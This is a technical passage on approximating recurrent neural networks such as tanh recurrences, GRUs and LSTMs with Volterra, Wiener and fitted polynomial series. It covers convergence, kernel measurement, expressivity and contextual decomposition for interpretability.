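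After enough zero inputs, any polynomial in a fixed number of recent inputs gives the same value whichever of the two states the recurrence is in, so it is wrong by at least 0.96 in one of them. *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits* (Boyd and Chua, 1985) describes circuits with fading memory as a very wide class, but one that excludes "truly nonlinear behavior".

One can still expand the recurrence around one of its stable states. At the upper state, the resting pre-activation is 1.915 and the slope of tanh there is 0.083. The first kernel is therefore 0.083 × 0.166^i, so the effect of a small input shrinks to about a sixth of its previous size at every step. For a single input of −0.3, the terms up to third order give a drop of 0.0334 in the state, and the true drop is 0.0336. For inputs in this range, the recurrence behaves like one with a short, fading memory.

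For constant inputs, the series converges up to size 0.533, the size at which a negative input eliminates the upper state and leaves only the lower one. The series also diverges for constant inputs above +0.533, even though the upper state still exists there. For a single pulse, the radius of convergence is 2.48 for the state at that step, 2.03 one step later and 1.94 after two steps. It continues to fall towards 1.915, the size at which a negative pulse switches the recurrence to the other state. The series can therefore describe the immediate effect of a pulse of −2, but not the new state that follows.

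### Stored bits and formal languages

A neuron that stores one bit is enough for some useful computation. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2023) studies tanh networks whose neurons form a sequence. Each neuron receives only the external input, its own previous state and the states of the neurons before it in the sequence. Knorozova and Ronca ask which regular languages such a network can recognise. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise, which means it can tell strings in the set from all other strings.

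If the recurrent weights are positive, the recurrences can recognise exactly the star-free languages. Roughly, these are the languages that a machine can recognise without counting in cycles. "An a has occurred since the last b" is star-free, while "the number of a's is even" is not. The basic component is a flip-flop, which stores one bit and accepts the commands set, reset and read. Read leaves the bit unchanged. The recurrence with w = 2 can approximate a flip-flop if inputs of 3, −3 and 0 stand for set, reset and read.

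A Volterra series cannot describe this recurrence because the read command can occur any number of times between when the bit is set and when it matters. Some star-free languages are easier, such as the strings that end in a, which require a network to remember only one symbol. A neutral symbol is one that can occur any number of times without affecting the output. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2024) shows that, among all languages with a neutral symbol, regular or not, the networks with positive weights recognise exactly the star-free ones. A polynomial with a fixed number of lags cannot recognise any language with a neutral symbol that also depends on the other symbols, because adding enough neutral symbols pushes all the others out of range.

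Even with unlimited lags, a series of fixed order would fail on some tasks. Suppose each input is 1 or −1 and the task is to report whether the number of −1s is even. The answer is the product x_1 x_2 … x_t, a single term of order t. Averaged over all sequences, this product is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower order, so no such polynomial has a smaller mean squared error than a constant guess of zero. A third-order series therefore does no better than guessing zero on sequences of four or more inputs. Fully connected tanh networks, in which neurons can also feed back into earlier ones, can solve this task at any length by combining flip-flops.

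### What a fixed order can compute

The recurrence h_t = x_t h_{t-1}, started at 1, computes the same product. It is linear in its state but not in its inputs, because the state is multiplied by the current input. The order of its expansion grows with the length of the sequence, unlike that of linear recurrences with a constant matrix A. Some recent linear recurrent networks use such input-dependent matrices. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes how, if these matrices are also non-diagonal, a linear network can solve the parity task and harder state-tracking problems, such as combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects.

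If a recurrence loses its multiplication, applying nonlinear functions to its output does not replace it. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) shows that networks with nonlinear functions only between layers, not inside a recurrence, cannot in general track a state over arbitrarily long sequences, however many layers they have. Boyd and Chua's approximations have a similar design. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) explains that stable linear dynamics followed by a polynomial readout can approximate any system with fading memory. All the memory is in the linear system, which forgets past inputs, so the polynomial can only combine what remains.

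Whether an update is linear also affects how much parallel processors can speed up the computation. A linear recurrence amounts to a product of matrices, one per step. Processors can multiply these in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, so a sequence of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* therefore treats linear recurrent networks as shallow arithmetic circuits, meaning networks of additions and multiplications whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

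Nonlinear recurrences can solve problems for which no such shortcut seems to exist. The paper proves that a recurrent network whose update is a small ReLU network can simulate a multi-stack machine, which can carry out any computation. One number in the state encodes each stack, and the update adds or removes the stack's top item. If the precision of these numbers may grow polynomially with the input length, some of these networks solve P-complete problems, the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. If NC ≠ P, meaning that some problems in P have no very fast parallel solution, NC circuits, whose depth is a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length, cannot reproduce those networks.

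A fixed-order Volterra series is easy to compute in parallel. A third-order series over 1,000 scalar inputs has about 170 million terms. With enough processors, one can compute every term at once, then add them in pairs in under 30 rounds. For any fixed order, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. So if NC ≠ P, no fixed-order series with readily computable coefficients can match every nonlinear recurrence at every length.

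This conclusion does not depend on fading memory, since the series may use all the lags. But it concerns the worst case over all networks and lengths, for ReLU updates with growing precision. A tanh network trained to predict the next note in a tune may be close to a third-order polynomial over the few hundred steps it processes. If the length and starting state are fixed and the inputs are bounded, some polynomial approximates the network as closely as desired, because the network's state is a continuous function of finitely many numbers. The order of that polynomial may have to rise with the length, as it does for parity.

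## Polynomials fitted to the inputs a network receives

Some polynomials approximate a tanh recurrence accurately far beyond the radius of convergence of its Taylor series, but truncating that series does not produce them. One can look for such a polynomial by minimising the average error over the inputs the network receives. The fitted polynomial is accurate over a wider range than the Taylor polynomial, but its coefficients depend on those inputs.

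### The best polynomial for tanh

Suppose that the pre-activation u has a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The straight line cu that comes closest to tanh(u) minimises E[(tanh(u) − cu)²], where E denotes the average over u. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = E[u tanh(u)], since E[u²] = 1. Integration by parts then gives

c = E[tanh'(u)] ≈ 0.606

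The best coefficient is therefore the average slope of tanh over the distribution, whereas the Taylor coefficient is the slope at zero, which is 1. A wider distribution puts more weight on the flat ends of the curve, so the average slope falls from 0.826 for a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.365 for a standard deviation of 2. *A unified view on weakly correlated recurrent networks* (2013) compares these two ways of linearising a recurrent network and also finds a smaller slope after averaging, in an example where the mean activity lies near the steepest part of the curve.

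The advantage of fitting grows with the order. These are the root-mean-square errors for a standard normal u:

| Order | Taylor polynomial | Error | Best polynomial | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 0.43 | 0.606u | 0.17 |
| 3 | u − 0.333u³ | 0.90 | 0.788u − 0.061u³ | 0.07 |
| 5 | u − 0.333u³ + 0.133u⁵ | 3.26 | 0.873u − 0.118u³ + 0.006u⁵ | 0.04 |

The cubic and quintic Taylor polynomials have larger errors than a constant guess of zero, which has an error of 0.63. About 12% of the pre-activations lie outside the Taylor series' radius of convergence of 1.571, where the Taylor errors are very large. Near zero, however, the Taylor polynomials are more accurate than the fitted ones. At u = 0.1, the Taylor cubic matches tanh to five decimal places, while the fitted cubic gives 0.079 instead of 0.100.

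### Hermite polynomials

The fitted coefficient of u changes from 0.606 to 0.788 to 0.873 as the order rises, because u, u³ and u⁵ are correlated and each new power takes over part of what the others described. Hermite polynomials avoid this. The first three odd ones are

He_1 = u

He_3 = u³ − 3u

He_5 = u⁵ − 10u³ + 15u

Under the standard normal distribution, the average product of any two different Hermite polynomials is zero. One can therefore fit each coefficient separately, and it keeps its value when further terms join the sum:

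tanh(u) = 0.606 He_1 − 0.061 He_3 + 0.0057 He_5 − …

The coefficient of He_n is the average of the nth derivative of tanh, divided by n!. The Taylor coefficient uses the derivative at a single point instead. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of tanh(u). The linear term accounts for 93.0% of this variance, the cubic term for 5.6% and the quintic term for 1.0%.

The mean squared error of the Hermite series goes to zero as terms are added, for any function with a finite average square, even one that isn't smooth. For the unit that clips its input at ±1, the first Hermite coefficient is 0.683, the probability that a standard normal input isn't clipped, whereas the corresponding Taylor coefficient is 1.

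### The Wiener series

The Wiener series applies this idea to systems with memory. Let the input be Gaussian white noise, meaning that each x_t is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The order-n Wiener term is a polynomial in present and past inputs that has no correlation with any polynomial of lower order. At second order, for example, it is

Σ κ_2(i, j) x_{t-i} x_{t-j} − s² Σ κ_2(i, i)

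where the subtraction removes the average of the squares. As Franz and Schölkopf (2006) explain in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression*, cutting the series off at any order gives the polynomial of that order with the smallest mean squared error.

The kernels κ_n follow the same rule as the Hermite coefficients. Each entry is the corresponding Volterra entry with the derivative averaged over all input sequences instead of taken at the operating point. For the scalar recurrence without a bias, the first Wiener kernel is

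κ_1(i) = w^i E[tanh'(u_t) tanh'(u_{t-1}) … tanh'(u_{t-i})]

The formula contains one slope for each time the input has passed through tanh.

This makes the kernel depend on the strength of the noise. Higher-order Volterra terms correlate with single inputs, so they contribute to κ_1:

κ_1(i) = k_1(i) + 3s² Σ k_3(i, j, j) + …

where the sum runs over j. With the third-order kernel derived earlier, this becomes w^i [1 − (i + 1)s²/(1 − w²)] plus smaller terms. For w = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the correction reduces the coefficient of the present input by 1.3% and that of the input five steps back by 8%. Stronger noise therefore makes the network's linear memory look shorter, although the weights are the same. The Volterra kernels do not change, because they are derivatives at a fixed point and s does not enter them. The same thing happens in measurements of living systems. Eggermont and Smith (1988),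 in *White Noise Analysis of Non Linear Systems*, point out that measurements of the auditory system give different results at different sound levels.

The Wiener series can represent recurrences far outside the range where the Volterra series converges. Kubota, Takahashi and Nakajima (2019), in *A Unifying Framework for Information Processing in Stochastically Driven Dynamical Systems*, tested the scalar tanh recurrence with w = 0.95, whose Volterra series converges for all input sequences only if the inputs are smaller than 0.008. They used twelve input distributions, several with no upper limit, and built a set of uncorrelated polynomials for each. These are Hermite polynomials for Gaussian inputs and Legendre polynomials for uniform inputs, and Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation can construct them for distributions that have no standard family. In all twelve cases, the polynomials together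 explained all of the state's variance.

### Measuring kernels with noise

One can estimate the Wiener kernels without knowing anything about the inside of a system. Lee and Schetzen (1965), in *Measurement of the Wiener Kernels of a Non-linear System by Cross-correlation*, introduced the standard method. To find κ_1(i), feed in white noise, multiply each output by the input from i steps earlier, and average over time. Inputs at other lags are independent of x_{t-i}, so their linear terms average to zero, and what remains is κ_1(i) s². In general, for different lags,

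κ_n(i_1, …, i_n) = average of h_t x_{t-i_1} … x_{t-i_n}, divided by n! s^{2n}

If two lags are equal, the lower-order terms also correlate with the product of the lagged inputs, so one has to subtract those terms from the output first. The inputs need not be white. Schetzen, in *Measurement of the Kernels of a Nonlinear System by Crosscorrelation*, treats correlated Gaussian noise as white noise passed through a linear filter, and corrects the measured averages for that filter.

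Weak noise gives kernels close to the Volterra kernels but makes them hard to measure. For the recurrence with w = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the third-order entry for lags 0, 1 and 2 is about −0.04, and estimating it to within 0.01 from the raw outputs takes more than ten million time steps. Halving the noise multiplies the number of steps by about 16. Subtracting accurate lower-order terms first would greatly reduce it.

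Franz and Schölkopf also note that the method usually needs tens of thousands of samples and treats measurement noise as part of the system. They add that it minimises only the average error, so its predictions can be drastically wrong for inputs that white noise rarely produces. For a language model, one such input might be an ordinary sentence, since random sequences of words almost never form one.

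### Polynomial kernel regression

Fitting a polynomial to examples by least squares avoids the need for white noise, but the number of monomials makes the direct calculation impractical. Franz and Schölkopf get around this with a kernel function, which is a measure of similarity between two inputs and is unrelated to the kernels of a Volterra series. If x and x' are two lists of past inputs and x·x' is the sum of their products lag by lag, then

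(1 + x·x')^p

contains every product of up to p inputs from x, matched with the same product from x'. The best polynomial of order p on N examples has the form Σ α_n (1 + x·x_n)^p, where x_n is the nth example. One therefore has to solve for N numbers α_n, however many monomials there are. The Volterra coefficients remain accessible. For p = 3, the third-order entry for lags i, j and l is the sum over examples of α_n times the example's inputs at those three lags.

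In their first experiment, Franz and Schölkopf measured how a computer monitor distorts brightness. Regression's errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of cross-correlation, which remained less accurate even with 1,000 examples. Their second test system raised one weighted sum of 256 pixels to the fifth power. Its fifth-order kernel has about 9.5 billion distinct coefficients, but the pattern of weights was recognisable after 2,500 noisy examples.

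That success depended on the system's structure. When there are far fewer examples than coefficients, many polynomials fit the data equally well, and the method picks one with small coefficients. To recover the weights, Franz and Schölkopf also looked specifically for a single weighted sum. A tanh recurrence has no such simple form, so an individual coefficient fitted to a small dataset may reflect the fitting method more than the network.

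*Infinite-dimensional next-generation reservoir computing* (2024) extends polynomial kernel regression to all past lags and arbitrarily high orders. *Reservoir kernels and Volterra series* (2022) gives recursions that compute the similarities this regression requires.

### Reading kernels from a trained network

Another approach is to train a network to imitate a system and then calculate the kernels from the network's weights. Wray and Green proposed this in 1994 for feed-forward networks that receive a fixed number of delayed inputs. Suppose that hidden unit r has bias b_r, weight p_r(i) on the input at lag i, and output weight a_r. Expanding its activation function in a Taylor series gives

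k_n(i_1, …, i_n) = Σ a_r c_n(b_r) p_r(i_1) … p_r(i_n)

where the sum runs over hidden units and c_n(b_r) is the nth Taylor coefficient at the bias. Each unit contributes one product of factors, so the rank of every kernel is at most the number of hidden units. Andersson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Convolutional Networks in System Identification*, describe the method and note that one can expand around zero or, if that series does not converge, around the bias. Marmarelis and Zhao (1997) used hidden units with polynomial activation functions, a separate one for each unit, which removes the need for a Taylor series.

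Automatic differentiation extends the idea to deeper networks. *Model discovery to link neural activity to behavioral tasks* trains a convolutional network to predict neural responses from recent stimuli, then obtains the first two kernels from the network's first and second derivatives.

All these formulas assume that the state does not feed back. If the network also receives its own earlier outputs, each of those outputs is itself a series in past inputs, and one has to substitute it and collect terms. Suppose that the output rests at zero. Let P(i) be the total first-order weight on the input at lag i, and V(m) the total first-order weight on the output from m steps ago. Then

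k_1(i) = P(i) + Σ V(m) k_1(i − m)

so a network with ten delayed inputs and outputs can have a memory much longer than ten steps. Higher orders also collect products of lower-order kernels, as in the tanh recurrence.

Preston, Rogers and Worden (2026) do this calculation in *MIMO Volterra kernel recovery in the frequency domain using neural networks* for networks of 32 tanh units with feedback from the outputs. They trained the networks on simulated masses joined by springs, some of which had quadratic and cubic forces, so they could compare the results with kernels derived from the equations of motion. With two masses and no measurement noise, a network fed its own predictions had an error of about 0.02% of the output's variance. The first two kernels closely matched the true ones. The third had the right overall shape but larger errors, partly because its formula uses the first two.

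With five masses and 5% noise, the prediction error rose to 4.9%, and some second-order kernels deviated clearly at high frequencies. Preston and colleagues also found that a network trained on too little data can fit its training data very well and still have kernels that barely resemble the true ones. They truncated the tanh series at third order because higher orders caused trouble outside the radius of convergence.

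### Replacing feed-forward layers

If the weights are known, one can fit the best polynomial without generating data. Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive the formulas in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, for several activation functions. A weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian, so each unit's pre-activation is Gaussian with a known mean and variance. Finding the unit's polynomial then requires only averages over one variable, such as the average slope of tanh. Multiplying each unit's polynomial by its output weight and adding the results gives the polynomial for the layer.

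Quadratic polynomials explained well over 95% of the variance in the outputs of networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. This is a strong result for such a low order, but the image task is simple and the networks make only a single pass through one hidden layer. The unexplained variance could still matter for images near the boundary between two digits.

The number of coefficients limits how far one can improve a poor fit by raising the polynomial's degree. With 784 pixels, the full quadratic table has about 615,000 entries per output, and the cubic table has about 482 million. Belrose and Rigg caution that their formulas may not extend usefully to inputs that are neither Gaussian nor a mixture of Gaussians. For such inputs, they suggest starting from the formula and then training the coefficients on real examples.

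### Fitted polynomials inside a recurrence

Replacing a feed-forward layer with a polynomial does not change the layer's inputs. The pre-activation in a recurrence, however, contains the previous state, so its distribution depends on the update itself.

Takasu and Aoyagi (2025), in *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, show how to find this distribution for a large network with random weights, independent noise in each neuron and a weak shared input. If g sets the strength of the recurrent weights, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and φ is the activation function, then the variance v of the pre-activation satisfies

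v = σ² + g² E[φ(u)²]

where u is normal with variance v. The unknown v appears on both sides because the neurons' outputs create part of the variance that they receive. When a readout uses only a few neurons, the share of a past input's variance that it can recover falls by a factor of (g E[φ'(u)])² per step.

For an S-shaped curve based on the error function with slope 1 at zero, and with g = 1.2 and σ = 0.5, these equations give v = 0.79 and a factor of 0.64. Using the slope at zero would give a factor of 1.44, which would mean a memory that grows with time. So even a linear approximation can describe a strongly driven network reasonably well if it uses the average slope.

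Replacing φ with a polynomial changes E[φ(u)²], which changes v and therefore the distribution the polynomial should be fitted to. One could refit the polynomial to the new distribution and repeat, but this can fail when the polynomial is nonlinear. For example, with w = 0.8, the best cubic for a standard normal pre-activation is 0.788u − 0.061u³. If a pre-activation exceeds about 5.8 in absolute value, the recurrence without further input alternates in sign and grows without bound. With Gaussian inputs this will eventually happen, so the long-run distribution needed for the fit does not exist.

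It may take a very long time, though, because a standard normal variable exceeds 5.8 in absolute value only about once in 150 million draws. For the cubic Taylor polynomial, the threshold is only 2.6, which such a variable exceeds about once in a hundred draws. Feedback widens the distribution and makes crossing either threshold more likely, but crossing the fitted cubic's threshold is still far less likely.

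Errors also accumulate before the approximate recurrence diverges. If the polynomial's root-mean-square error is e at every step and the recurrence passes on at most a fraction w of the existing error, the total stays below e/(1 − w). With e = 0.07 and w = 0.8, this limit is 0.35, which is large for a state between −1 and 1. The actual error may be much smaller, but the limit assumes that the approximate recurrence produces the pre-activations for which e was calculated.

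A truncated Wiener series fits one polynomial to the whole map from past inputs to the present state. This avoids both problems because the polynomial's output is never fed back into it. However, the polynomial has many monomials and accounts only for inputs at the lags it includes.

### Coefficients of a network and its data

A fitted polynomial can be exact on the data and still misrepresent the network elsewhere. Take the scalar recurrence with w = 0.5, start it from zero, and let both inputs be 1 or −1 at random. For all four possible sequences,

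h_2 = 0.165x_1 + 0.716x_2

The formula is exact because any odd power of 1 or −1 equals the number itself, so all the odd powers merge into the linear terms. The Volterra series, by contrast, has first-order coefficients of 0.5 and 1 and infinitely many higher-order terms, and it diverges when both inputs are 1.

The network adds its inputs independently, as in the formula, when they change between 1 and −1. But if x_1 is 1 and x_2 is 0, the state is 0.363 and the formula gives 0.165. Researchers often test an explanation by setting an input to zero, but this explanation does not hold there.

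Unobserved noise can also alter the coefficients. Kotoku, Martínez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing the information processing capacity of physical systems from noisy observations*, consider a unit with the output (5u³ − 3u)/2, where u is uniform between −1 and 1. This output has no linear correlation with u. If Gaussian noise with variance σ² is added to u, the output averaged over the noise gains a linear term, 7.5σ²u. With σ = 0.2, this term accounts for 17% of the variance of the averaged output, although the unit is unchanged.

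The fitted coefficients usually predict a network's state on familiar inputs better than the Volterra kernels do, especially when memory is long and the Volterra series converges only for tiny inputs. They are harder to use as an explanation, because two networks with the same weights can have different fitted kernels if they received different inputs, and a large linear coefficient may come partly from cubic interactions. The Volterra kernels do not have this ambiguity, but they may describe the network badly, or not at all, near a typical input.

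## Expanding gated recurrences such as the LSTM and GRU

Many recurrent networks contain gates. A gate is a sigmoid whose output multiplies another signal, so it sets what fraction of that signal passes. The order-by-order method still works for these networks, but the multiplication adds interactions between inputs that a plain tanh recurrence lacks.

### The GRU and LSTM updates

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two gates. Apart from one extra bias, *Framing RNN as a kernel method* gives its update as

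r_t = σ(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r)

z_t = σ(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t + b_z)

n_t = tanh(r_t ⊙ W_n h_{t-1} + U_n x_t + b_n)

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ n_t

where σ is the sigmoid. The candidate n_t is a proposed new state. The update gate z_t sets how far the state moves towards it, and the reset gate r_t sets how much the old state contributes to it.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector, the cell state s_t, alongside h_t. It has a forget gate f_t, an input gate i_t and an output gate o_t, all with the same form as z_t, and a tanh candidate g_t:

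s_t = f_t ⊙ s_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(s_t)

If f_t and i_t were constant, the cell would be a sum of its past candidates, with weights that decay exponentially at a fixed rate. *Kernel-Based Approaches for Sequence Modeling* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from such a cell and reaches a model close to the LSTM by letting the gates vary.

### A scalar GRU

Take a GRU with a single unit, no reset gate and no biases. Let a be the pre-activation of its update gate and c that of its candidate:

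a = w_z h_{t-1} + u_z x_t

c = w h_{t-1} + x_t

Near zero, the sigmoid is about ½ + a/4 and tanh is about c. Multiplying these two straight lines gives ½c + ¼ac, which contains a product of two weighted sums. In a plain tanh recurrence, replacing the curve by a straight line would leave a linear network. The whole GRU update is

h_t = ½(h_{t-1} + c) + ¼ a (c − h_{t-1}) − c³/6 + …

where the omitted terms multiply four or more factors of a, c and h_{t-1}.

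To first order, the new state is halfway between the old state and the candidate. The second-order term is proportional to the gate's pre-activation a times the gap between them, so the state moves more than halfway to the candidate if a is positive and less than halfway if a is negative. If there is no gap, the gate has no effect. For example, if h_{t-1} = 0.2 and the candidate's pre-activation is c = −0.2, the first-order terms give 0 for any a. With a = 0.8, adding the second-order term gives −0.080, while the exact state is −0.074. With a = −0.8, the approximation is 0.080 and the exact state is 0.077.

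Unlike a tanh network, this GRU does not need a bias to have even-order terms around zero. Reversing the sign of a changes the gate's value from σ(a) to 1 − σ(a), so reversing the sign of every input does not simply reverse the sign of the state. The GRU's second-order product a(c − h_{t-1}) can also have either sign, whereas the second-order source in a tanh unit has a fixed sign because it is a multiple of a square.

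The order still grows if we replace both activation functions with linear approximations. Since a and c both contain the previous state, the highest order can double at every step. If the gate depends only on the current input, the highest order rises by one per step.

Sentiment classifiers need interactions of this kind. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, expand trained networks to first order around approximate fixed points. In that approximation the effects of separate words add up, so "not" cannot change the effect of "bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, measured how much each of 10,000 common words changed a GRU's sensitivity to the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely"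 were among the words with large effects. The shift in the state caused by "not" or "extremely" faded over 5 to 10 steps.

Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, close to that of a model that ignores word order. Adding modifier effects to such models recovered more than 90% of the GRU's advantage over them. This is good evidence that a few interactions between a modifier and the words after it account for most of what the GRU gains from word order. It doesn't show that second-order terms are enough, because the measured change in sensitivity includes every power of the modifier's effect on the state. The curvature of tanh may also contribute to this change, alongside the gates.

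### Restoring the reset gate

With a reset gate, the recurrent part of the candidate's pre-activation becomes σ(ρ)w h_{t-1}, where ρ is the reset gate's own pre-activation. To first order in the inputs, the gate is ½, so it halves the recurrent weight. Redefine c as ½w h_{t-1} + x_t. The update is then

h_t = ½(h_{t-1} + c) + ¼ a (c − h_{t-1}) + ⅛ w ρ h_{t-1} + …

The new second-order term strengthens or weakens the old state's contribution to the candidate. When w is positive, a positive ρ increases that contribution. The two gates also act together through a third-order term, (1/16) w a ρ h_{t-1}, which is a product of three different weighted sums. This term would be present even if every activation function were linear.

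The reset product can change the behaviour of a whole network. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, study large GRUs with random weights and expand the equation for the mean squared state, C, at a fixed point. Let α_h and α_r be the strengths of the recurrent weights in the candidate and the reset gate. With no reset bias, a non-zero fixed point has to satisfy

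1 = α_h²/4 + (α_h²/16)(α_r² − 2α_h²) C + …

The −2α_h² term comes from the flattening of tanh and the α_r² term from the reset gate, and the two have opposite effects. Without the reset gate's term, small non-zero solutions appear only when α_h exceeds 2. If α_r is above √8, they already exist for α_h slightly below 2.

### A forget gate close to 1

Gates that preserve memory for a long time operate on the flat part of the sigmoid, where their Taylor coefficients beyond the constant term are small. For example, an LSTM forget gate with a pre-activation of 5 has a value of 0.9933 and a slope of 0.0066. Raising the pre-activation by 1 for a single step changes the stored value by less than 1%, which seems safe to ignore.

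A lasting change has a much larger effect:

| Forget-gate pre-activation | Gate | Steps until 37% is left | Share left after 149 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9820 | 55 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 149 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 404 | 0.69 |

Suppose a value was stored 149 steps ago and the gate's pre-activation has been shifted by δ ever since. The expansion has one second-order term for each step, proportional to the stored value times the shift at that step. Each coefficient is only 0.0025, but the 149 terms add up to 0.37δ times the stored value. For δ = 1, this is as large as the amount that would have remained without the shift. Dropping every coefficient below 0.01 would remove all of these terms, and the expansion would then show no effect from the shift.

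Each second-order term contains the gate's change twice. The 11,026 pairs of different steps each have a coefficient of about 0.000016 and add up to 0.182δ². The curvature of the sigmoid contributes another 149 terms with coefficients of about −0.0012, which add up to −0.181δ². The two groups almost cancel, leaving a total below 0.001δ². Dropping the pairs because each is small would therefore introduce an error of 0.18δ².

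The size of the sum also depends on the inputs. If the gate's pre-activation varied independently at each step, with a standard deviation of 1, the second-order terms would mostly cancel and leave a typical total of 0.03. So before dropping small coefficients, one has to add up related terms, using input sequences the network is likely to receive.

Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, avoid part of this problem by expanding only in the previous state and leaving the dependence on the current input exact:

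h_t ≈ v(x_t) + A(x_t) h_{t-1}

Here v(x_t) is the update from a zero state, and A(x_t) is a matrix that depends on the current word. Unrolling the recurrence gives one term, A(x_t) … A(x_{i+1}) v(x_i), for each earlier word x_i. Each term depends on all the words from x_i to x_t, so it can represent effects such as negation.

This approximation still loses some gate products. In an LSTM, the previous state consists of s_{t-1} and h_{t-1}. The effect of h_{t-1} on the forget gate multiplies s_{t-1}, so it is second order in the state and the approximation drops it. When Sun and Lu predicted one step ahead from the true state, the average error was 15–22% of the state's size for GRUs and 33–47% for LSTMs, depending on the weight decay. The missing forget-gate term may explain some of the difference, but they did not test it separately.

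They also trained the simplified recurrences from scratch as language models. On a standard collection of news text, the simplified GRU had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 111.1, compared with 110.1 for the full GRU. The simplified LSTM had a perplexity of 113.2, compared with 109.8 for the full LSTM. The missing products seem to matter little for this task, although retrained weights can compensate for terms that an existing network relies on.

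### Products of gates over many steps

One can also expand the effect of a small change in an earlier state on a later one. This effect is a product of Jacobians, matrices that describe how a small change in each state alters the next. Training a recurrent network by gradient descent uses the same products. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) expands them for networks that have the GRU's update rule but no reset gate, with either one gate for the whole network or one per unit. It leaves LSTMs and full GRUs for future work.

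Each Jacobian is a sum of two matrices. The first treats the gate's value as constant. The second, G, accounts for the state's effect on the gate. Like the second-order term of the scalar GRU, G is proportional to the difference between the candidate and the old state. Multiplying out n Jacobians would give 2^n terms. Livi keeps the term with no G and the n terms with exactly one. As in the moving-centre expansions of a tanh network, the coefficients are specific to one input sequence.

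To test the truncation, Livi multiplied G by a number ε and varied it. The error grew as ε² up to ε = 1, the network's actual value, as expected if the terms with two factors of G dominate the remainder. The median size of G relative to the other matrix was about 0.15 with a single gate and 0.04 with one gate per unit. These results are encouraging, but the ε² pattern alone doesn't show that the error is small. The test inputs were smooth signals chosen to keep the gates in a moderate range, and Livi warns that the approximation may fail for strongly saturated gates. The forget-gate example shows that even a tiny correction at each step can add up when memory is long.

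Livi also tried a much cruder method, predicting sensitivity to earlier states from the product of the gate values alone. It correctly predicted that the sensitivity declines with distance, but not by how much. In a task of adding two marked numbers from a sequence, the sensitivity followed the gate product raised to a power of about 0.30 with a single gate and 0.58 with one gate per unit. With a power of 0.30, the sensitivity falls only eightfold when the gate product falls a thousandfold.

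Livi attributes the gap to both the influence of the state on the gates and the part of the state that each update leaves in place. The second cause is probably important, because the product uses z_t, the fraction of the state that is replaced, while memory depends on the fraction that is kept, 1 − z_t. A network with a constant gate has no G, yet its fitted power on the same task was 2.15, so terms with G cannot be the only reason for the gap.

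### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, an earlier method that splits gate products without using a power series. To find how much a chosen phrase contributes to an LSTM's prediction, it divides both the cell state and the hidden state at every step into a part attributed to the phrase alone and a part that involves other words.

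The method first splits each curve. If a tanh receives y_1 + y_2, the share of y_1 is

½[tanh(y_1) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y_1 + y_2) − tanh(y_2)]

This is the average effect of adding y_1 before and after y_2. With more inputs, the average covers every order of adding them. For y_1 = 1 and y_2 = 3, the shares are 0.383 and 0.616, which add up exactly to tanh(4). After splitting the gates and the candidate like this, Murdoch and colleagues multiply out f_t ⊙ s_{t-1} and i_t ⊙ g_t. They credit the phrase with products whose factors come only from the phrase, or from the phrase and a bias. Products that mix the phrase with other words go into the other part.

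Unlike a Taylor expansion, this method needs no operating point and has no radius of convergence. In the example above, a Taylor series would start with contributions of 1 and 3 and then diverge. But each input's share depends on the other input, rather than being a fixed coefficient. If y_2 were 0, the share of y_1 would be 0.762 instead of 0.383. Averaging also splits any interaction in the nonlinearity equally between the two inputs, whereas a Taylor series gives the interaction its own terms. The part attributed to the phrase can therefore still change when the surrounding words change.

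On movie reviews, contextual decomposition's scores for single words correlated at 0.76 with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier, compared with 0.72 for the best of four other methods. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, one of the other methods did slightly better (0.56 against 0.52). Contextual decomposition differed more from the others on phrases. In "used to be my favorite", it was the only method to score "favorite" as positive. Subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the whole phrase also separated positive negations such as "isn't a bad film" from negative ones such as "isn't very interesting". These tests show that the scores agree with the meaning of the text, but they are weaker evidence about how the LSTM computes its answer.

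Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, list 15 products in the cell update, 5 of which the original method assigns to the phrase. Their version lets the user choose which products to assign to it, for example to include information from the phrase that later words let through a gate. They also found that always adding the bias first, as the original method does, gave the bias too large a share. With their version, they traced a language model's preference for singular verbs and masculine pronouns partly to defaults stored in its weights, while plural and feminine forms depended more on the words in the sentence.

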